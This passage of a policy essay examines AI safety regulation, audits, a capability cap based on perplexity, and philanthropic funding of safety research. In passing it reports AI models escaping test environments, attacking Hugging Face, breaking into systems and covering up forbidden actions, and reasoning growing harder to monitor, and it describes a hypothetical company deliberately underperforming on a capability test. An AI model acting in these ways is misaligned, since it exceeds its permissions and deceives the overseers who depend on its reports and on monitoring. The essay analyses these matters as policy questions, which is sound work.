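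Cyber defense is the easiest of these programs to check against independent advice, because another part of the British government has said what would have stopped recent attacks. On November 24, 2026, a month after the Treasury's announcement, the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's assessment that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen.

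Good cybersecurity is mostly dull work, such as installing updates promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping backups where an intruder cannot reach them. Britain is instead putting a total of £130 million into AI-based cyber defense, through the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability center (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

On an unfavorable reading, ministers chose a new program with a striking name over maintenance that nobody would notice. Neglected maintenance has hurt the country before. The National Audit Office concluded in 2017 that basic precautions could have protected the National Health Service from WannaCry, a malicious program that had disrupted hospitals that May. A software update that closed the hole had been available for about two months, but hospitals needed somebody to install it, which is routine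 work that ministers don't publicize.

The favorable reading is that finding flaws is itself good practice, since a hospital cannot repair a weakness it does not know about. AI tools may be able to search the systems of thousands of organizations, at a cost no single hospital could afford. The government also can't buy good practice for everyone, because £130 million divided among Britain's more than five million businesses comes to less than £26 each. A central service that warned the most exposed organizations might do more good than a tiny subsidy for every business.

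Which reading is closer to the truth depends largely on whether organizations have more trouble finding flaws or fixing them. Suppose they have 1,000 serious flaws between them. If *f* is the share that somebody finds and *r* is the share of those that get fixed before an attacker uses them, then:

flaws closed in time = 1,000 × *f* × *r*

With invented figures, here is what the same improvement of 30 percentage points achieves at each step:

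| | Found | Fixed in time, of those found | Flaws closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 50% | 300 |
| Better searching | 90% | 50% | 450 |
| Faster repairs | 60% | 80% | 480 |
| Both | 90% | 80% | 720 |

An improvement of the same size helps more at the weaker step. Better searching could also achieve much less than the table suggests. If the repair staff can fix only 300 flaws a year, finding another 300 just adds to their backlog. The National Cyber Security Centre's assessment suggests that following known advice is the weaker step, and AI tools that find flaws more cheaply will make the shortage of repairs worse unless they also help fix them. HM Treasury says only that the new center will identify vulnerabilities.

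The agency based its assessment on attacks it saw, and the most skillful intruders are the most likely to escape notice. Attackers could also adapt. If every hospital installed its updates tomorrow, some attackers who now rely on old flaws would look for new ones, and good practice would then stop fewer attacks than "nearly all". Spending on better tools before that happens could be sensible, since the government is buying protection for the next several years.

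The vulnerability center is therefore easier to defend than the Cyber Shield. Good practice requires the work it does, though its value depends on whether the vulnerabilities are then fixed. The Shield reserves £25 million, about 40 percent of its money, to support British AI and security firms. That looks more like industrial policy than a preference for visible safety. It could be good industrial policy, but it is a doubtful response to attacks that ordinary precautions would have stopped.

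The center will probably not be able to scan every hospital and local council at once. If it chose at random which to scan first, it could compare the two groups after six months, at little extra cost, to see how many known flaws each still had. The results would help the government decide whether to spend the next £70 million on finding flaws or fixing them. Officials could publish the totals without telling attackers which hospitals were exposed.

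In the United States, the president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defense, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The cut is more than 40 times the increase the request proposes for testing AI models. This could support the argument that funders favor visible measures, since quiet, preventive work would lose money while AI gained it. But the administration also tried to shrink the agency the year before, and Congress may reject the cut.

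## What laws and voluntary commitments make AI companies do

A legislature can order companies to do safety work at their own expense, and the kind of law it passes strongly influences what they spend the money on. If the law requires published reports, companies have to hire people to write them. Making companies liable for the damage their models cause gives them a reason to fund whatever prevents damage, including work that outsiders will never see.

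### Four kinds of duty

To reduce food poisoning, a city could make restaurants write a hygiene plan, employ a trained food-safety manager, pass an inspection, or pay whenever a customer falls ill. Rules for AI companies can similarly require them to produce a document, hire a person or firm, pass a test, or reduce a measured harm.

A clerk can confirm that a restaurant has the plan and the manager without entering the kitchen. An inspector has to know what a safe kitchen looks like. Charging restaurants for the illnesses they cause requires no knowledge of kitchens, but someone has to trace each illness to a restaurant.

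A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

cost of obeying < chance of being caught × penalty

The penalty for breaking a rule includes lost customers and bad publicity as well as fines. Companies have a strong reason to follow rules that require documents, since anyone can notice a missing report. But a company that publishes a useless report may run almost no risk of being penalized for it.

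Lawmakers need duties that a court can enforce, and a court can check whether a company produced a required document. A law that mostly requires companies to produce documents is therefore weak evidence that its sponsors wanted something to show voters.

### Publishing a safety framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside audit or sets a test that models must pass.

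Most of the leading companies already had safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could do much better by adopting measures from each other's frameworks.

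The frameworks were especially weak at specifying how much risk a company would accept. All 12 scored below 25 percent on this, often because they used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so readers cannot predict what they would do.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, not what they did. A company could raise its score by rewriting the document, and would get no credit for careful work it never wrote down. Low scores are also less damning in a young field than they would be in aviation, as the researchers acknowledge.

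SB 53 may encourage companies to make vague commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Suppose one company promises to stop training any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of bioweapons knowledge, and another writes that it may consider a pause. Only the first company can break its commitment, and its lawyers will probably warn it of that risk before it next revises its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, though they did not attribute this to the law.

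A regulator can encourage effective safety measures by reading a company's safety framework before accepting it. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, and the office can send back a framework that makes no commitments.

California's SB 53 also uses an easily stated number, 10²⁶ training operations, to decide which models count. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. Duties that apply only above the threshold may therefore miss some of the most capable models. The law partly provides for this by requiring a state department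 to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers at each company: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

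The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hiring |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Hiring |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Document |
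| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Document, unless somebody tests the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A meeting |

The auditor therefore starts a month before the standards are due. During that month, she could check whether the safety team exists and has any authority, compare the company's conduct with its published framework, run her own tests on its models, and ask what it had changed since its last incident. She could not report that the company met the accord's minimum standards, because they might not exist yet.

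The standards may not help her much when they come. The White House describes them as "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in a statement reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If this means that each company writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had met a very low one. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments is to publish what they find.

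One reason to hire an auditor early is that she can warn the company that a draft standard is too vague to audit while it is still easy to change. But if she helps write the standard, she will later be auditing her own work. The companies' four-week deadline for finding an auditor is harder to defend, because federal agencies that bought technology against a deadline tended to buy worse technology.

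Only the internal controls reduce harm directly, and they have the latest and loosest deadline. This could be because the White House wanted something to announce by the new year, or because hiring people is quicker than building controls that work.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already requires some companies to hire auditors of algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

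The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = share of the group selected / share of the most-selected group selected

If a tool picks 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law requires an employer to hire a firm and produce a document, but it sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to reduce bias. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one with a ratio of 1.

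For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from only 18, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from only 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely determines the decision, for example by counting for more than any other factor, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. If a company's website shows no audit, the company may have ignored the law, decided the law did not apply, or not used such a tool, and an outsider cannot tell which. Although the law was meant to make bias checks visible, outsiders could confirm that an employer had complied but could not confirm a violation.

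The city did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about tools covered by the law were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

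Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so an employer who ignored the law for a year could owe about $546,000. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), complying costs less than the expected fine once the chance of being caught exceeds about 4 percent. But with only two complaints in two years across the whole city, few employers had reason to think their chance of being caught was that high.

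The leading AI developers are less likely to hide in this way because they are few and well known, and reporters would notice a missing framework within days. The lack of a passing mark is a more worrying precedent. An AI company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report and still meet all of the accord's commitments due by December 31.

### Vouching for work the public cannot see

A company has good reasons not to publish how its monitoring works, because attackers would read it too. Published documents therefore can't show the public whether such hidden measures work, but an independent expert can audit them in private and report only the conclusion.

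In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system for auditing AI companies. Auditors would have access to a model's internals and training records, and to the company's safety decisions and staff. They would examine models the company uses only internally as well as those it sells. Only a few members of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summarized or redacted version.

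A clean public summary is better evidence of safety when the auditor had more access to the company. Suppose that one company in five has a serious gap in its safeguards. Suppose also that an auditor with deep access would find such a gap 70 percent of the time, that an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show her would find it 20 percent of the time, and that neither would report a gap that doesn't exist.

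| | Chance of a serious gap |
|---|---|
| Before any audit | 20% |
| After a clean report, limited access | 17% |
| After a clean report, deep access | 7% |

The two reports could be identical word for word, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the level of assurance each audit provides. They recommend the lowest of their four levels as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors get more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word.

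Readers also have to trust the auditor, who often works on terms the company sets. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a cooling-off period for people who move between the two. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress set up in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal.

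These measures could deal with dishonesty, but even an auditor with full access cannot check what nobody yet knows how to measure, such as whether monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules depends, for audits and other things, on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, which is close to what Michael Power found in accounting.

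### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a company must achieve |
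|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standard |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, plus liability for some harms |

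MONITOR and SAFE go beyond documents and hiring, because a company could complete all the paperwork and still be unable to release its model. Their effectiveness would depend heavily on the test. If it were fixed and published, companies would know what to train for. Evaluators who work inside a company could vary their tests without notice, as undercover testers do at airports, and could examine a model before the company's own staff began to use it. Voters would see almost none of this, so a legislator who cared only about appearances would have little reason to prefer such testing to a public certificate.

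SAFE also comes closest to making companies pay for harm itself, because it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as breaking into another company's computers. Liability gives companies a reason to adopt safeguards that reduce harm, whether or not outsiders can see them. If a secret safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion loss from 1 percent to half a percent, it saves the company $10 million on average, so it is worth buying.

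Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the company could pay at most $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the company, so the company would not buy it. Testing before release matters most for these risks.

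Hashim and colleagues call time SAFE's "biggest problem". The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

### A limit measured by perplexity

SAFE would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which raises the question of how to measure them. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on November 30, 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well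 a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2.

The proposal is attractive because perplexity is a single number that different companies could compute in the same way on the same text, and because a limit could restrict companies before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in December and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

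A company that wants to stay under a capability limit can make its model do badly on the test, which is easier than cheating to do well. In a hypothetical case, the limit requires a perplexity of at least 3 and a company's model scores 2.5. During the test, the company mixes the model's predictions with random guesses, so that each correct word gets only 80 percent of the probability the model gave it. This raises the measured perplexity to about 3.1, which meets the requirement, and the company can remove the guesses afterward.

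An inspector with access to the model could catch this trick but could do less about the shift to reinforcement learning, which involves no deception. A limit on predicting text would make other routes to capability more attractive, just as a bonus for punctuality drew Holmström and Milgrom's contractor away from careful work. Anthropic's objection holds even though the company competes with OpenAI and may have its own reasons to dislike the measure. Several measures, some of them undisclosed, would be harder to evade than one, but also harder for outsiders to check.

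### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters of the accord and of laws like SB 53 can concede that a framework or a newly hired auditor does little by itself. They argue that such duties lead companies to develop habits, hire staff and keep records that a later law can build on. Critics fear that a weak rule lets everyone feel that the problem is under control, which reduces the will to do more.

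Suppose a weak rule would prevent 2 units of harm and a strong one would prevent 20. Passing the weak rule is then worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of getting the strong one by more than 10 percentage points. If the weak rule would prevent almost no harm, passing it is a mistake even if it lowers that chance only slightly.

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. O'Brien and Miller reported that some of these commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would do the auditing. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". An executive order followed within weeks, requiring developers of the most powerful models to share test results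 with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More than three years after the first commitments, the companies are again promising to hire auditors.

Company frameworks have done better as a first step. They began as voluntary promises. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, and warned that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which made publishing the frameworks compulsory and attached fines, but did not require the audits. SB 53 can hardly have reduced support for passing SB 1047, which had already been vetoed.

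In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish frameworks and use licensed outside verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, but it would have overridden many state laws. One critic told Roll Call (2026) that it turned the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of what it took away from the states. By December, all three leading proposals left stronger state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

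The accord and the state laws evidently did not end the demand for further measures, but they may not have increased it either. Several companies disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments, and Jacobs and Beyer both cite such incidents as reasons to act. Lawmakers might therefore have written the same bills even if nobody had published a framework.

The June draft points to a more definite danger than complacency. A weak federal law that forbids states to go further blocks stronger rules even when there is still the will to pass them. The accord cannot block stronger rules, but a president who would rather companies policed themselves can cite it as a reason to wait, even though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. An expiry date would make it harder for a weak rule to stay in force after it has stopped being useful. If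 the accord lapsed after two years unless the auditors had published their findings, the companies and the White House would have to defend what it had achieved before they could renew it.

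## What philanthropies and AI companies choose to fund

Foundations and companies with patient investors do not have to win elections, so they can fund a researcher for ten years without showing the public anything. But the people who choose the projects still answer to boards, donors or managers, who may be no better than voters at judging the work.

### Pressure without voters

Program officers at foundations have to explain what their grants achieved. A published benchmark is easy to put in a report, while a theory of how AI systems form goals may take years to produce anything they can describe. Unusual grants can also put their reputations at risk, because colleagues are more likely to remember an odd grant that failed than a good one that was never made.

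Short grants add to the pressure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *Request for Proposals*, its call for AI governance projects with a January 2026 deadline, typically offers one- or two-year grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. A researcher on a one-year grant may have to start applying for the next one after eight or nine months, and needs results to show by then.

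Companies also have reasons to fund work that they can use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on models that anyone can download, paid in credits for Tinker, the company's own service for training models. The credits help researchers who want to retrain a model hundreds of times, but they don't cover a salary for someone doing a year of theoretical work.

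A target that outsiders can check may still be a good one. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run from April to September, and completed the goal in October, almost three months early. The bounties gave the system a real standard to meet, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. Dated goals suit problems like this one, where the company already had a technical path in mind, but not open questions such as how a model might come to deceive its developers, because nobody can sensibly promise an answer by a set date.

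### What the grant records show

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing much faster than funders' staff could easily handle. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. The last column is the 2026 figure divided by the number of staff.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | 2026 giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
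| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |

Coefficient's 226 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. At that size, the OpenAI Foundation's two staff members would have to make about 140 grants to spend $250 million. They will probably make fewer, larger grants or rely on other people's judgment, and both approaches favor organizations that are already well known.

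The most recent breakdown of grants by type of work is old and covers little money. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* traces it to an analysis of Open Philanthropy's records, which found that 68 percent of $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That share is poor evidence of a lasting preference for measurable work, because it covers one year and follows a special call. Open Philanthropy had asked in late 2023 for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents, so it received many of them. In 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, some of them theoretical.

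No comparable breakdown exists for the much larger sums since then. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, reports that Coefficient's main AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million for part of 2026. The public database omits at least three large grants announced in 2026: $160 million to an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These total about $240 million, about as much as the fund lists for that year, so a breakdown based on the database could miss half of the 2026 money.

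The listed grants are also difficult to sort. One writer who searched the 2025 list for policy work found three grants, and a reader then named five more, each above $1 million. Large grants also often support a whole organization. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood investigated the incident in which an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. Redwood also does technical research that few outsiders can judge, and a single grant can pay for both kinds of work.

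Public records don't show what share of private money goes to visible measures, or whether that share is rising. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* finds that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving went to AI, but it sorts grants by cause, not by kind of work. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, let alone how they divide it.

Philanthropies fund little political advocacy even though it is easy to see, so visibility is not all that matters to them. One reason they don't fund more is American tax law. Gifts to groups that can lobby without limit are not deductible, and private foundations face extra rules when they support such groups. Some large funders also worry about looking partisan.

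Donors' wealth may also affect what philanthropies fund. Stan reports that the next wave of safety money depends on the stock listings of two AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that established donors, not only AI company employees, have much of their wealth tied to AI. Such donors could be reluctant to support rules that would lower AI companies' value. There is no direct evidence of this, and many of these donors have funded critics of the industry.

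### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, the cryptographer Wei Dai (2025) argues that some popular safety work may do harm even when it succeeds. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see and understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while such a problem is clearly unsolved, but they may well release one with a serious problem they do not recognize.

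Suppose a legible problem will take ten years to solve and an illegible one will take eight. Companies release a powerful system as soon as they see nothing wrong with it. They would therefore release it after ten years, when researchers have solved both problems. If a philanthropist pays to have the legible problem solved in five years, the companies will release the system three years before researchers solve the illegible one. If she had instead spent the money on explaining the illegible problem to the companies, they would have waited until both were solved.

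Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that working on a highly legible problem may have low or negative value. Legibility in his sense describes problems rather than measures, so it differs from visibility as defined here. A secret filter for bioweapons requests, for instance, is a hidden measure against a legible problem.

The argument depends on whether leaders really wait. One reply to Dai points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, though outsiders were testing its successor by November. A delay of weeks would not give researchers time to solve a deep problem that nobody had noticed.

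Let *q* be the chance that leaders would wait for a solution to the legible problem, and assume that the wait would be long enough for researchers to solve the illegible one too. Let *A* be the harm from releasing a system with the legible problem unsolved, and *B* the harm from releasing it with the illegible one unsolved. Then:

benefit of solving the legible problem = (1 − *q*) × *A* − *q* × *B*

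If *B* is twice *A*, solving the legible problem does good as long as *q* is below one third. Fixing obvious faults is valuable if leaders are reckless enough to release systems that have them. Dai's advice fits the case where leaders are fairly careful but overlook some problems.

Dai's post followed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's announcement that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). One reader doubted that this work would bring dangerous AI any closer. The reader argued that Anthropic would not delay a model because the document describing its character was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and the model would arrive just as soon.

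The same reader objected that researchers can often make the most progress on a problem once it is legible, because they can then reproduce it in experiments. Dai mentions a similar point from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, that work on today's models may teach researchers what they need to solve harder problems later. Dai responds by asking whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on even less legible problems.

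Another reader thought Dai had not gone far enough, arguing that solving legible problems can make the illegible ones worse. For example, training a model on human ratings stops it from giving obviously bad answers, but may also teach it to produce answers that only look good to its raters.

Funders struggle most to tell a neglected problem from an unimportant one. Several readers asked Dai for examples of illegible problems, but he was reluctant to give any in the post because people would tend to dismiss a truly illegible problem as unreal. He later listed problems he had tried to explain over the years. But a crank could also say that people dismiss his project because they don't understand it, and a program officer can't fund everyone whose work she doesn't understand.

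Funders could act on the argument more modestly by paying researchers to turn obscure worries into experiments or clear explanations that a company's engineers could dispute. If a worry is baseless, it would be easier to show that.

Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, suggests that it might do more good to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. That is likely true, but leaders still wouldn't know when to stop waiting. Comparing two red teams' findings helps estimate how many ordinary flaws remain, but it could not reveal a kind of problem that neither team had thought to look for.

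### Safety work that removes warning signs

A related argument, made after the Hugging Face incident in 2026, is that a company spends more on safety when systems misbehave in public, because customers and governments get worried, and less when nothing goes wrong. A philanthropist who pays for work that prevents embarrassing incidents may therefore only replace money the company would have spent.

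If a philanthropist gives $10 million for better monitoring of AI systems and the company that runs them cuts its own monitoring budget by $8 million, total spending on monitoring rises by only $2 million. She could do more with the same money by funding work that no company has a commercial reason to do, such as developing methods for verifying that countries are complying with an AI treaty.

Preventing a small incident may make a large one more likely, because the small one could have led to rules that prevent greater harm. Suppose an incident would do 1 unit of harm and has a 30 percent chance of leading to rules that prevent 5 units. Preventing it avoids 1 unit of harm but gives up an expected 1.5 units of prevention. If the chance of getting those rules is below 20 percent, preventing the incident is better even by this reasoning.

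That chance is hard to estimate. Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cited incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, so warnings can prompt legislators to act. But people also forget warnings, as most New Orleans voters seem to have done within three years of Katrina. Warnings can also lead to poor measures, as shoe removal at airports may show.

The argument holds only for a limited time, as its proponents accept. Once AI systems are capable of taking control from people, the first clear sign of inadequate safety might be an irreversible disaster. Strong safeguards would then be essential, and nobody knows exactly when that point will come. A funder who withheld help in the hope of a useful accident would also be risking the safety of people who had no say in the decision.

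It gives a better reason to object to measures that hide problems without fixing them. Google did this when it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which removed warnings but left at least part of the danger. A funder can support work that prevents harm and insist that companies report the failures it catches, so that those failures still serve as warnings without causing an accident.

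### How grantmakers choose

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group, which had closed after several funders turned it down, published a long criticism of AI safety grantmaking. He had found nobody on the grantmaking teams of five major funders who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. His rejection letters contained no scores and little explanation. He wanted funders to publish criteria, score applications on each one, and explain in writing any decision that departed from the scores.

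As a disappointed applicant, he had an interest in the matter, but he could still be right about the process. In reply, one grantmaker worried that applicants would try to earn points through useless activity, such as arranging hundreds of meetings with congressional staff. Another had once hoped to estimate how much each grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. A third said his fund deliberately used people with different principles.

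The funders used some formal methods. Open Philanthropy published criteria such as an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, though it weighed them as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, had its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold.

Formal criteria could strengthen the preference for measurable work. For example, a rubric might give 70 points for results that reviewers can count, such as papers and users, and 30 for the importance of the problem. The two proposals below are invented.

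| | Countable results (of 70) | Importance (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new set of test questions | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A theory of how deception arises | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The test questions score higher, though the theory might be worth far more. Reversing the weights would reverse the result only if reviewers agreed on what was important, and safety researchers often disagree about which proposal is better. If half of them give the theory 30 for importance and half give it 0, its average is 15, close to the score of many ordinary proposals. The countable results then decide the ranking, even if they carry fewer points. Applicants who read the rubric will also put more effort into whatever it counts, as Holmström and Milgrom predict.

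Written criteria still have an advantage because people can criticize them. If a foundation gave 70 percent of its points for countable results, somebody would probably complain, but an unwritten preference for the same results could last for years. A sensible compromise is to publish the criteria and ask reviewers to score importance separately. An application that one expert loves and another hates should get a second look instead of an average score.

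Critics also say that funders favor applicants with publications, well-known employers and friends in the field. Capable people in Lagos or Jakarta may do good work that grantmakers never see. Credentials are themselves a kind of visible measure, since checking where an applicant works takes less expertise than judging her ideas.

Coefficient Giving accepts independent applicants from any country in its governance call, although it warns that grants to foreign charities may need more checks. Its *Project Tailwind* also asks founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", which is close to what critics say funders neglect. But open eligibility doesn't show whether credentials affect the decisions. A funder could test this by removing names and employers from the applications given to half its reviewers, then comparing their scores with the other half's.

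### Anthropic's interpretability team

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, work. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had shifted its priorities over the past year toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will also continue some basic research on how models think and how they generalize from training.

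Lindsey gives several reasons. Models have tried to break into real computer systems and to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the company needs to know why. Reading what a model writes may also become less reliable for catching such behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Fully explaining how a model works has also proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better.

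Parts of this look like a move toward visible work. Lindsey mentions a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment", and managers can judge a tool that catches bad behavior next year more easily than a theory that may prove useful in ten years. But outsiders mostly can't see the monitors. A company that wanted only to impress the public could publish attractive diagrams of a network's workings, which was easier under the old agenda.

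The shift makes more sense as a response to urgency. A project has no value if it finishes too late for its results to be used, so its expected value depends on how long researchers have. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that the opportunity to use the results disappears, a project that takes 18 months has a 59 percent chance of finishing in time, and one that takes six years has a 12 percent chance. To have the same expected value, the longer project's results would have to be five times as valuable. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, they would have to be only 1.6 times as valuable.

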